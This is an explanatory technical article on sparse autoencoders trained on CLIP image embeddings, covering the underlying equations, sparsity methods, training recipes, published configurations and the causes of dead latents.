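# Sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP image embeddings: features, dead latents and reconstruction trade-offs

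## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a CLIP image embedding?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI released in 2021. The name now also covers open reimplementations such as OpenCLIP. The image network turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers called the image embedding. The text network turns a sentence into a vector of the same length, and training makes the two vectors similar when the sentence describes the picture. Image search, classifiers and larger vision-language models use the image embedding as a compact record of what a picture contains.

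A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a CLIP image embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a learned dictionary of thousands. The individual numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning, but researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as golden retrievers, snow or a white border around the picture.

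### How CLIP produces the embedding

The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes training on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The image network produces vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the text network produces $t_1, \dots, t_N$, and the training code computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text:

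$$s_{ij} = \frac{v_i \cdot t_j}{\|v_i\|\,\|t_j\|}$$

This gives an N × N table with the N true pairs on its diagonal. For image i the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

where τ is a learned scale called the temperature. The loss is small when the true caption scores well above the other N − 1 captions in the batch. A matching term runs down the columns and asks which image belongs to each caption. This is what "contrastive" means: true pairs move together and false pairs move apart. The outcome is one space that holds both kinds of vector, although images and texts keep to separate regions of it (the modality gap).

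Most CLIP image networks are vision transformers with names such as ViT-B/32 or ViT-L/14, where the letter gives the size (base or large) and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network turns an image into a vector. The network cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a class token that corresponds to no patch. A stack of layers then updates all the tokens, and information can pass between tokens in each layer. After the last layer, the network discards the patch tokens, rescales the class token and multiplies it by a projection matrix. The product is the image embedding, also called the pooled embedding because one vector stands for the whole image. It has 512 numbers in the ViT-B models and 768 in ViT-L/14.

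### Why single coordinates are hard to read

Part of the reason is CLIP's loss, which depends only on cosine similarities. Applying the same rotation to all the image and text vectors leaves these similarities unchanged, so a rotated CLIP would match pictures to captions exactly as well, with different numbers in every coordinate. The loss therefore does not push any coordinate to line up with a concept such as "dog" or "snow". We should expect each concept to spread over many coordinates, and each coordinate to mix many concepts.

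The embedding also has too few dimensions to give each concept its own, since photographs can show far more than 768 different things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of SAEs trained on a language model, uses "superposition" to mean that a layer of n dimensions represents many more than n features, each as a direction. This is possible because two random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of typically about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. If we add 20 such directions, each with strength 1, the sum's component along any other random direction is typically about 0.16, which is easy to distinguish from the component of roughly 1 along a direction that was included. With 400 directions in the sum, the 0.16 grows to about 0.72, and the two cases become hard to distinguish. Many concepts can therefore share a smaller number of dimensions, provided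 that any one image involves only a few of those concepts.

The sparse-feature hypothesis is that a CLIP embedding is close to a weighted sum of fixed directions, that only a few of these directions are used for any one image, and that people can recognise what the directions stand for. An SAE can do well on the first two claims and still learn directions that people can't recognise. Joseph and colleagues trace the idea to Olshausen and Field, who in the 1990s modelled sensory input as sums of a few elements from a large set.

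Superposition remains a hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed it in very small networks but claimed only to "suspect" it in real ones. The paper's best argument was that the small networks predict polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and which researchers do observe. A unit that responds to only one recognisable thing is called monosemantic. Joseph and colleagues found polysemantic neurons in CLIP's inner layers by looking at the images that activate each neuron most. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Papers that apply SAEs to CLIP are often less careful. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026), for instance, assumes that the embedding holds superposed signals for an SAE to separate.

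### The equations

The SAE takes the finished embedding as its input and leaves CLIP untouched. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard form in two lines:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

- $x$ is the image embedding, with n numbers (768 for ViT-L/14).
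- $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned vector of the same length. The SAE subtracts it at the start and adds it back at the end, so it can absorb whatever all embeddings have in common.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$, the encoder matrix, has one row of n numbers for each of the m hidden units, or latents.
- $b_{\text{enc}}$ holds one number per latent. A negative value works as a threshold.
- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest alone.
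- $z$ holds the m activations. Most should be zero for any given image.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$, the decoder matrix, has one column of n numbers per latent. This column is the latent's direction, and all the columns together are the dictionary.
- $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The residual $x - \hat{x}$ is whatever the dictionary failed to capture.

For each latent, the SAE takes the dot product of the shifted embedding with that latent's encoder row, adds the threshold and sets a negative result to zero. It then multiplies each decoder direction by its activation and sums the results. With 6,144 latents on a 768-number embedding, the SAE has about 9.4 million parameters. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) fixes every decoder direction at length 1, as many other papers do. Otherwise one could double a direction and halve its activation without changing the reconstruction,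 so activation sizes would be arbitrary.

Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, but that alone would not produce latents worth interpreting. For example, a dictionary with two latents per coordinate, one for each direction along the axis, would reproduce every 768-number embedding perfectly. It would have 1,536 latents, with 768 active at a time, and they would reveal nothing beyond the coordinates themselves. Training therefore also limits how active the latents can be, either with a penalty on the sum of the activations (an L1 SAE) or with a rule that keeps only the k largest (a TopK SAE).

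### An example in two dimensions

Take an embedding with two numbers, $x = (3, 5)$, set the biases to zero, and let the dictionary hold three directions of length 1:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (0, 1), \qquad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$$

Suppose that $d_1$ stands for dogs, $d_2$ for grass and $d_3$ for dogs on grass.

With $d_3$ alone, the best activation is the dot product 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8, which gives the reconstruction 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.48, 4.64). The residual is (−0.48, 0.36), so the squared error is 0.36, out of a squared length of 9 + 25 = 34. Using $d_1$ with activation 3 and $d_2$ with activation 5 removes the error but requires two active latents instead of one. Every SAE has this trade-off between error and sparsity, with thousands of directions instead of three.

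The example also shows a problem, which is that the same embedding can be broken down in more than one way. Activation 5 on $d_3$ plus activation 1 on $d_2$ gives (3, 4) + (0, 1), which is again exactly (3, 5). "Dog and grass" and "dog on grass, plus a little more grass" both reconstruct the embedding exactly with two active latents, so we can't use the reconstruction error or the number of active latents to tell which is right.

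If the encoder's rows copied the three directions, the dot products would be 3, 5 and 5.8. All are positive, so ReLU would keep all three, and the reconstruction would be (6.48, 9.64), about twice what it should be. The encoder therefore has to learn weights and thresholds that suppress overlapping latents, unless a TopK rule removes them.

### Expansion factor, L0, dead latents and explained variance

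The **expansion factor** is the number of latents divided by the length of the input, m / n. Zaigrajew and colleagues use factors of 8, 16 and 32, which give 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents for ViT-L/14.

**L0** is the average number of latents active on one image. Over M images, with $z_{ij}$ the activation of latent j on image i:

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \#\{\,j : z_{ij} > 0\,\}$$

Papers define L0 differently. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of active latents, but Zaigrajew and colleagues use L0 for the share of activations that are zero, so a higher value means a sparser code. One of their models, with 6,144 latents, has an L0 of 0.829 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This means that about 1,050 latents are active per image, more than the 768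 that the trivial coordinate-copying dictionary needs for perfect reconstruction.

A **dead latent** is one that never fires on a given set of images, meaning $z_{ij} = 0$ for every image i in the set. The count depends on the set, so the set has to be stated. For a TopK SAE with k = 64, Zaigrajew and colleagues report 335 dead latents on the training images and none on ImageNet. Definitions outside vision also differ. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which concerns language models, counts a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which concerns embeddings of scientific abstracts, counts a latent as dead if it does not fire during the last pass through the training data.

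**Explained variance** is the share of the variation among embeddings that the reconstructions recover. Its complement is the **fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)**:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \mathrm{FVU}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean embedding of the dataset. The denominator measures how far the embeddings lie from that mean, so explained variance can't be computed for a single vector. The 0.36 out of 34 above is a relative error of about 1%, which doesn't mean that 99% of the variance is explained. Papadimitriou and colleagues report an R² score, which serves the same purpose as explained variance.

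The difference can be very large. If we add a second embedding, (3, 4), to the example and again allow only $d_3$, the new vector is exactly 5 × $d_3$, so the total error stays at 0.36, which is 0.6% of the total squared length of 59. But the mean of the two embeddings is (3, 4.5), and their squared distances from it add up to only 0.5. The FVU is therefore 0.36 / 0.5 = 0.72, and the explained variance is 28%. The problem doesn't show up in cosine similarity either, since (3, 5) and its reconstruction have a cosine of 0.995. The same mistake is easy to make with real CLIP embeddings. As Papadimitriou and colleagues note, image vectors crowd into one cone-shaped region of the space, so any two of them have a good deal in common, which an SAE can reconstruct without recovering anything that tells them apart.

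### Three different inputs that papers call "CLIP"

An SAE can take its input from several points in the image network, and papers often name these points imprecisely. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) trains SAEs on the class token after the last layer, which it calls the CLIP image embedding. In another experiment, it uses existing SAEs trained at layer 11 of ViT-B/32 and averages their activations over the patches. By contrast, *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) treats work on pooled embeddings and work on patch tokens as separate strands of research.

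| Input to the SAE | Numbers per vector (ViT-B; ViT-L/14) | Vectors per image | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final projected embedding | 512; 768 | 1 | Zaigrajew and colleagues; Papadimitriou and colleagues |
| Class token at an inner layer | 768; 1,024 | 1 at each layer | Dreyer and colleagues; Joseph and colleagues |
| Patch tokens | 768; 1,024 | 49 (B/32), 196 (B/16) or 256 (L/14) at each layer | Ro and colleagues; Joseph and colleagues |

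CLIP rescales and projects the class token from the last layer to produce the final image embedding. For some purposes the two are nearly equivalent. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, trains an SAE on the class token of ViT-L/14, which has 1,024 numbers. But the projection maps those 1,024 numbers to 768, so it removes at least 256 independent directions (the same holds for ViT-B, which goes from 768 to 512). An SAE trained on the class token has to use latents for variation that the final embedding does not contain, and its explained variance includes that variation.

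The rescaling step, called LayerNorm, divides the class token by the spread of its entries, which depends on all the active latents at once. A latent therefore has no fixed effect on the final embedding. Dreyer and colleagues had to include a factor for the size of the whole class token when they estimated how much one latent contributes to the match between an image and a caption.

Patch tokens are even less comparable to the final image embedding. In ViT-B/32, Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active latents per patch token, with more at the centre of the image than at the edges. The class token had far fewer in the early layers and became much less sparse around layers 6 and 7. An L0 of 500 is therefore ordinary for a patch token, but for the same model's final embedding it would barely improve on listing the 512 coordinates. The patch figure also covers only one of 49 patches, and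 it can't be converted into a count for the whole image because different patches may activate the same latents or different ones.

The number of dead latents also depends on the input. Ro and colleagues train on four randomly chosen patch tokens from each ImageNet image, so each latent has four chances to fire per image, compared with one for a pooled embedding. The expansion factor depends on the input too. Dreyer and colleagues train 30,000 latents, which is about 39 times the length of the class token in ViT-B/16 and would be about 59 times the length of the model's final embedding.

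## How is one trained, step by step?

Training an SAE on final image embeddings takes little compute, because CLIP processes each image only once and the SAE trains on the stored embeddings. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on a single A100 data-centre graphics processor. Their paper reports nearly every setting, from the choice of images to the learning rate, and most other teams follow the same steps with different data or a different sparsity rule.

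### Images and embeddings

Researchers first choose the CLIP image encoder, which sets the length of the embedding vectors. Zaigrajew and colleagues used ViT-L/14 and repeated the work on ViT-B/16. Their images came from the training set of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), which has about three million captioned pictures from the web. An SAE doesn't need the captions or any labels because it is trained only to reconstruct its input.

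The training images limit what an SAE can learn, because a direction absent from all their embeddings does not help reduce the training error. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) also trained on CC3M in *Discover-then-Name*. They found mostly coarse concepts and no very detailed ones, such as the body parts of birds, and attributed this to the size and nature of the dataset. ImageNet is unbalanced in a different way, since more than a tenth of its 1,000 classes are kinds of dog.

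Each image then goes through CLIP once, and the resulting vector is stored. At four bytes per number, three million vectors of 768 numbers take up about 9.2 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one A100. Random crops and flips would give the SAE more varied data, but every altered copy would need its own pass through CLIP, so Rao and colleagues left them out to save time.

### Centring and rescaling

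Zaigrajew and colleagues first subtract the mean embedding, which removes most of what CLIP's image embeddings have in common. They compute separate means for images and texts, because the modality gap would put a shared mean between the two groups.

They then multiply all the vectors by one constant so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 27.7 for vectors of 768 numbers. A typical coordinate then has a size of about 1, whether the encoder outputs 512 numbers or 768, which makes it easier to reuse settings across encoders. Using a single constant keeps the differences in length between images. Papadimitriou and colleagues instead scale every embedding to length 1, which removes those differences.

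An activation is large or small only relative to the length of the embedding. An activation of 15 would be large for an embedding of length 27.7 but implausible for one of length 1.

### Starting values

Training starts from these values:

- $b_{\text{pre}}$ starts at the geometric median of the embeddings, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few unusual embeddings pull it less than they would pull the mean.
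- $W_{\text{dec}}$ starts with random numbers, so the dictionary begins as a set of random directions.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ starts as the transpose of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each latent therefore responds at first to embeddings that point along its own decoder direction.
- $b_{\text{enc}}$ starts at zero.

With random directions and no thresholds, a latent's score for an image is as likely to be positive as negative. An SAE with plain ReLU activations and 6,144 latents therefore starts with about 3,072 of them active on each image, and training has to make it sparse.

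The encoder and decoder start out equal, but Zaigrajew and colleagues leave the two matrices "untied", so each one changes separately during training. The encoder can then learn to suppress overlapping latents, which a copy of the decoder directions could not do in the (3, 5) example.

The decoder columns also have to keep length 1, since an L1 SAE could otherwise halve its penalty by doubling every column and halving every activation, without making the activations any sparser. The published recipe gives the decoder columns a starting length of 0.1 but also requires length 1, and both can't hold from the first step. Perhaps the implementation copies the short columns into the encoder before scaling the decoder's to length 1, but anyone reproducing the work would need to check.

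### Dictionary size

Researchers choose the number of latents by trial and error. The largest SAE that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on ViT-L/14 has 24,576 latents and about 38 million parameters.

They tuned the learning rates and sparsity settings at an expansion factor of 8 and reused the best ones for the larger dictionaries. They trained for 30 passes through the data (epochs) at factors of 8 and 16, but only 20 at a factor of 32. A weak result at 32 could therefore come from the shorter training or the reused settings as well as from the dictionary's size.

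### The sparsity rule

All the common methods first compute one score per latent, the pre-activation:

$$u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$$

They differ in how they turn these scores into activations z, and in what they add to the squared error.

**L1.** The activations are $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

where λ sets the price of activity. The trouble is that the penalty falls on the size of the activations as well as on their number. Suppose that an embedding is exactly a times one decoder direction. The loss is then $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. With λ = 1, a true strength of 5 becomes 4.5, and a true strength of 0.5 disappears. Researchers call this activation shrinkage. A smaller λ reduces it but leaves more latents active.

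Values of λ are hard to compare between papers. Making all embeddings c times longer multiplies the squared error by c² but the penalty only by c, so λ = 0.003 at length 27.7 has the same effect as λ = 0.00011 at length 1. Averaging the squared error over the 768 coordinates, instead of summing it, also makes the penalty 768 times heavier relative to the error. For λ = 0.003, the shrinkage in the one-latent example would be 0.0015 with a sum and about 1.15 with an average.

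**TopK.** This rule keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}_k(u)\big)$$

The loss is the squared error alone, with no penalty that shrinks the surviving activations. The researcher sets the sparsity directly by choosing k, the number of activations to keep. Zaigrajew and colleagues used k = 32, 64, 128 and 256. They went no higher because earlier work on language models suggested that features stop being interpretable at larger values.

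The weakness of TopK is that it keeps the same number of latents for every image. With k = 64, a photograph of a plain white mug gets as many latents as one of a crowded street market. The SAE will probably use the mug's spare latents to encode small remaining parts of the embedding, while for the market it discards all but the 64 strongest latents.

Papers use the name "TopK" for slightly different rules. *Beyond Interpretability* keeps the k scores with the largest absolute value and applies no ReLU, so its latents can be negative. A negative activation subtracts the latent's direction from the reconstruction, which makes it harder to describe the latent by the images that activate it most.

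**BatchTopK** keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B images. For 4,096 images and k = 64, that means 262,144 activations out of about 25 million. The number of latents can vary by image as long as the average is 64, so the mug might get 20 and the market 150.

Ranking activations across a whole batch makes each image's code depend on the other images in the batch. To encode a single image after training, one normally replaces the ranking with a fixed threshold. The ranking also uses the raw size of activations, so an image with large activations gets more active latents whether or not it shows more things.

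**JumpReLU.** Here each latent has its own learned threshold θ:

$$z_j = \begin{cases} u_j & \text{if } u_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 turns a score of 1.5 into 0 and leaves a score of 5 unchanged. A ReLU with a bias of −2 would also turn the 1.5 into 0, but it would reduce the 5 to 3. JumpReLU's threshold therefore determines whether a latent fires without changing how strongly it fires. The number of active latents can vary from image to image.

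The original JumpReLU SAE, designed for language models, penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations. This count has no useful gradient because it stays constant until a score crosses its threshold, then jumps by one, so training uses an approximate gradient near the threshold. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings and found the two TopK methods more stable and easier to tune.

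**Matryoshka.** Named after the Russian nesting dolls, this method requires one SAE to reconstruct the embedding well at several sparsity levels at once. Zaigrajew and colleagues take a rising list of budgets $k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h$ and compute a reconstruction for each:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}_{k_i}(u)\big), \qquad \hat{x}_i = W_{\text{dec}}\, z_i + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The loss is a weighted sum of the errors:

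$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \,\|x - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

Uniform weighting sets every $\alpha_i$ to 1. Reverse weighting sets $\alpha_i = h - i + 1$, so the smallest budget counts most. With eight levels, reverse weighting gives the smallest budget 8/36 (22%) of the total weight and the largest 1/36 (3%), while uniform weighting gives each budget 12.5%. Even with equal weights, the small budgets should contribute most to the loss because their errors are the largest.

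The (3, 5) example had two exact codes, "dog" (3) plus "grass" (5) and "dog on grass" (5) plus "grass" (1), and TopK with k = 2 gives both the same loss. Matryoshka training can add a level with k = 1, which keeps only the larger activation. At that level, the first code reconstructs (0, 5), for a squared error of 9, and the second reconstructs (3, 4), for an error of 1. The Matryoshka loss is therefore lower for the second code, because its largest latent alone reconstructs the embedding more accurately. An L1 penalty would also be lower for the second code, since its activations add up to 6 instead of 8. We can't infer from either difference whether CLIP itself represents "dog on grass" as one thing.

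For a dictionary of 6,144 latents, the TopK budgets run from 64 to 6,144, roughly doubling each time. The last budget covers the whole dictionary, so TopK removes nothing at that level. After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the TopK rule and keep only ReLU. The loss does not directly penalise extra active latents in this mode, which helps explain how the reverse-weighted model can have about 1,050 latents active per image.

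The paper is inconsistent about the number of levels. It lists eight uniform weights but only seven reverse weights, from 7 down to 1. Doubling from 64 to 4,096 gives seven budgets, and adding 6,144 makes eight. With eight levels, the formula would give reverse weights from 8 down to 1.

A Matryoshka SAE needs one decoder pass per level during training, so training takes more compute, but using the trained SAE does not. Zaigrajew and colleagues also tried capping the activations, because some exceeded 15 and they suspected that latents with such large activations were mixing several concepts. The cap replaces each activation z with $c \cdot \tanh(z/c)$. With c = 10, for example, an activation of 5 becomes 4.6 and one of 20 becomes 9.6.

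Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that researchers working on language models independently proposed Matryoshka SAEs in late 2024. Those versions nest the dictionary, so a fixed first block of latents has to reconstruct the input alone, then a larger block that includes the first has to do the same, and so on. In the CLIP version, the levels depend on how strongly the latents activate, so a latent can belong to the coarsest level for one image and a finer level for another.

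**Matching pursuit**, a more recent alternative, picks latents one at a time. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) used it on CLIP and similar models in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. Each round finds the decoder direction that best matches the part of the embedding that is still unexplained, subtracts that direction's contribution and passes the rest to the next round. Two latents that stand for nearly the same thing are then unlikely to fire together, because the first leaves little for the second to explain.

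But the procedure is greedy. For (3, 5), it first picks "dog on grass", with activation 5.8, and then "grass", with activation 0.36. This leaves a squared error of 0.23, although two latents could have reconstructed the embedding exactly.

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained a second version of each SAE with an extra term that rewards an image and its caption for having similar codes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i^{\text{image}} \cdot z_i^{\text{text}}$$

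Here b is the number of pairs in the batch, and each code is first rescaled to length 1. The term has a weight of about 0.0001. Of the weights tried, from 0.000001 to 0.1, this was the largest that changed the explained variance by less than 0.05.

### The training loop

One training step in the recipe of Zaigrajew and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 4,096 stored embeddings.
2. Compute the scores, apply the sparsity rule and decode the result.
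3. Compute the loss and its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each parameter.
4. If the gradient is longer than 1, shorten it to 1, so that one odd batch can't do much damage.
5. Update the parameters and restore every decoder column to length 1.

With three million images, one epoch takes about 730 steps, and 30 epochs take about 22,000. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose 0.00005 for L1, 0.0005 for TopK and 0.0001 for Matryoshka.

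Some teams also interrupt training to revive dead latents, which are latents that have stopped firing. Rao and colleagues resampled these every 10 epochs, giving them new weights. Zaigrajew and colleagues did not, since only their TopK models had more than 1% dead latents.

### Where the recipe came from

Researchers began training SAEs on CLIP in 2024, soon after Anthropic and others had shown that they worked on language models. Hugo Fry trained one on the class token at a late layer of CLIP's ViT-L, rather than on the final embedding. Fry used ImageNet pictures, an L1 penalty and 65,536 latents, 64 times the length of the class token. Fry initialised the bias at the geometric median, as Zaigrajew and colleagues later did. To keep latents alive, Fry used "ghost gradients", an extra training signal for latents that have stopped firing.

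Rao and colleagues, working independently at the same time, used the final embedding as input. They adapted Anthropic's L1 setup and trained for 200 epochs. To choose a model, they compared five learning rates, five values of λ and expansion factors of 2, 4 and 8. They replaced CLIP's embeddings with each SAE's reconstructions and tested how well CLIP could still classify ImageNet pictures by matching them to class names.

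For CLIP's ResNet-50, an older type of image network with a 1,024-number embedding, the best settings by this test were λ = 0.00003 and 8,192 latents. These were the smallest penalty and the largest dictionary in the range, so better settings may lie outside it. The test also rewards faithful reconstruction, which tends to favour a weak penalty, and it doesn't measure whether people can recognise the features.

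*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, June 2024) describes a far larger dictionary, with 163,840 latents for a 1,280-number embedding, an expansion factor of 128. Daujotas trained the SAE on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, with untied weights and no resampling. The encoder was ViT-bigG-14, a large open reimplementation of CLIP. There were fewer than nine images per latent, compared with about 490 for the smallest dictionary of Zaigrajew and colleagues.

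Later that year, Daujotas trained another SAE with half as many latents (81,920) and more than three times as many images. The 5 million images came from LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. Daujotas tried several settings. No good metric existed for whether people can interpret a feature, so Daujotas chose between the finished SAEs by looking at pictures that an image generator had made from samples of their features. This method addresses interpretability, which the classification test leaves out, but another person might have chosen a different SAE.

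Both SAEs probably used the ViT-bigG-14 encoder, although the description of the later one names ViT-g-14, probably by mistake. The same description says the embedding has 1,280 numbers, which matches the output of OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG-14, while ViT-g-14 outputs 1,024. Daujotas also used the same image generator, Kandinsky 2.2, with both SAEs.

Zaigrajew and colleagues started with the settings of Rao and colleagues on ResNet-50, then adjusted them for ViT-L/14. Later teams moved away from L1. In 2025, Papadimitriou and colleagues settled on BatchTopK for their main experiments, which they ran on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 using embeddings of photographs and captions from the COCO dataset. Dhimoïla and colleagues used identical settings for all their SAEs on six encoders, so that any difference between SAEs with and without the alignment term would come from that term.

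### Published configurations

The table lists selected runs up to 2026. The rows for Fry and *Beyond Interpretability* concern the class token and are included only for comparison.

| Run | Encoder | SAE input | Training data | Latents (expansion) | Sparsity method | Revival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fry, 2024 | ViT-L | Class token, late inner layer (1,024) | ImageNet | 65,536 (64×); also 16,384 (16×) | L1, λ = 0.00008 | Ghost gradients |
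| Rao and colleagues | ResNet-50; also ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 | Final embedding (1,024 for ResNet-50) | CC3M | 8,192 (8×) for ResNet-50 | L1, λ = 0.00003 for ResNet-50 | Resampling every 10 epochs |
| Daujotas, June 2024 | ViT-bigG-14 | Final embedding (1,280) | 1.4 million ImageNet images | 163,840 (128×) | Not stated | No resampling |
| Daujotas, later in 2024 | Given as ViT-g-14, probably ViT-bigG-14 | Final embedding (1,280) | 5 million LAION-2B images | 81,920 (64×) | "Vanilla" SAE, presumably L1 | Not stated |
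| Zaigrajew and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | Final embedding (768) | CC3M images; some Matryoshka runs on captions | 6,144; 12,288; 24,576 (8×, 16×, 32×) | L1, λ = 0.001, 0.003, 0.03; TopK, k = 32, 64, 128, 256; Matryoshka, uniform and reverse | None |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Final embedding (512) | CC3M images | 4,096; 8,192; 16,384 (8×, 16×, 32×) | Same three methods | None |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues | CLIP (size not stated), SigLIP, SigLIP2, AIMv2 | Final embedding, scaled to length 1 | 600,000 COCO embeddings | 4,096 (stated for SigLIP2) | BatchTopK, k not stated | Not stated |
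| *Beyond Interpretability* | ViT-B/32; ViT-B/16 | Class token, last layer (768) | Unlabelled training images of each test dataset | 3,072 (4×) | TopK, k = 64 for B/32 and 256 for B/16 | Prunes latents that rarely fire |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | Six encoders, including ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 | Final embedding (512; 768) | 1 million LAION embeddings | 4,096; 6,144 (8×) | Matching pursuit, target L0 of 20, with and without the alignment term | Not stated |

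## Why do so many latents die, and does a larger dictionary make it worse?

A dead latent takes up space in the dictionary but contributes nothing to any reconstruction. Daujotas's first SAE had 163,840 latents, and about 105,000 of them (64%) never fired. A larger dictionary seems to be part of the cause, at least in TopK SAEs. When Zaigrajew and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on ViT-L/14, the share of dead latents rose from 5% with 6,144 latents to 38% with 24,576. Their L1 SAEs had no dead latents at any size.

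Dead latents also make a dictionary's stated size misleading. The SAE with 24,576 latents has a working expansion factor of about 20 instead of 32, because 38% of its latents are dead.

### How a latent gets stuck

Training improves a latent only through the images on which it fires. For a single image, the gradient of the squared error with respect to latent j's decoder direction $d_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2\,z_j\,(x - \hat{x})$$

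which is zero whenever the activation $z_j$ is zero. The encoder row gets no gradient either. If the latent's score is negative or too low for the top k, a small change in the score leaves the activation at zero and the error unchanged. A latent that never fires on any training image therefore has no way to improve its own weights.

A latent can die even if its score is often positive. If the encoder rows equal the directions for dogs, grass and dogs on grass, the earlier embedding (3, 5) gets scores of 3, 5 and 5.8. Under a TopK rule with k = 1, only "dogs on grass" fires. "Dogs" would fire on an embedding such as (5, 0), where the scores are 5, 0 and 3. But if every dog in the training set comes with a grass component at least half as large as its dog component, "dogs" never fires, so it gets no gradient to learn from.

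Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish these outranked latents from latents whose scores are negative on every input. Both kinds can revive only if other parameters change. An outranked latent starts firing when the activations of the latents ranked above it shrink. A latent with negative scores can fire only after the shared bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ moves, which shifts every latent's score at once.

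Simon and colleagues tested this on artificial data by holding the bias fixed. The latents with negative scores then never revived, while the outranked ones revived almost as fast as before, within about 200,000 steps. Zaigrajew and colleagues' longest runs on CLIP took about 22,000 steps. The comparison is rough because the artificial vectors had only 50 dimensions, but CLIP runs may stop before many outranked latents can revive.

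### Off-centre and uneven embeddings

Simon and colleagues investigated why the same training recipe gave almost no dead latents on GPT-2, a language model, and 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. AuxK, a widely used auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents, still left at least 75% of latents dead in the worst models they studied. They found that most of these latents were dead before training began.

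The reason is an offset that all inputs share. Let μ be the mean input and $w_j$ the encoder row of latent j. With the biases at zero, the latent's score is

$$w_j \cdot x = w_j \cdot \mu + w_j \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The term $w_j \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, the latent can never fire, and if it is large and positive, the latent always has a high score, whatever the input contains. Simon and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They derive the expected share of dead latents for random starting weights and 100,000 test inputs:

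$$P(\text{score never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is the number of latents, and 4.26 is roughly the largest of 100,000 standard normal draws. With γ = 3, about 8% of latents never have a positive score, whatever the size of the dictionary. The share that never reaches the top 64 is much higher and grows with the dictionary, from 81% of 6,144 latents to 92% of 24,576. So if the embeddings are off-centre, a larger dictionary starts out with a larger share of dead latents under TopK.

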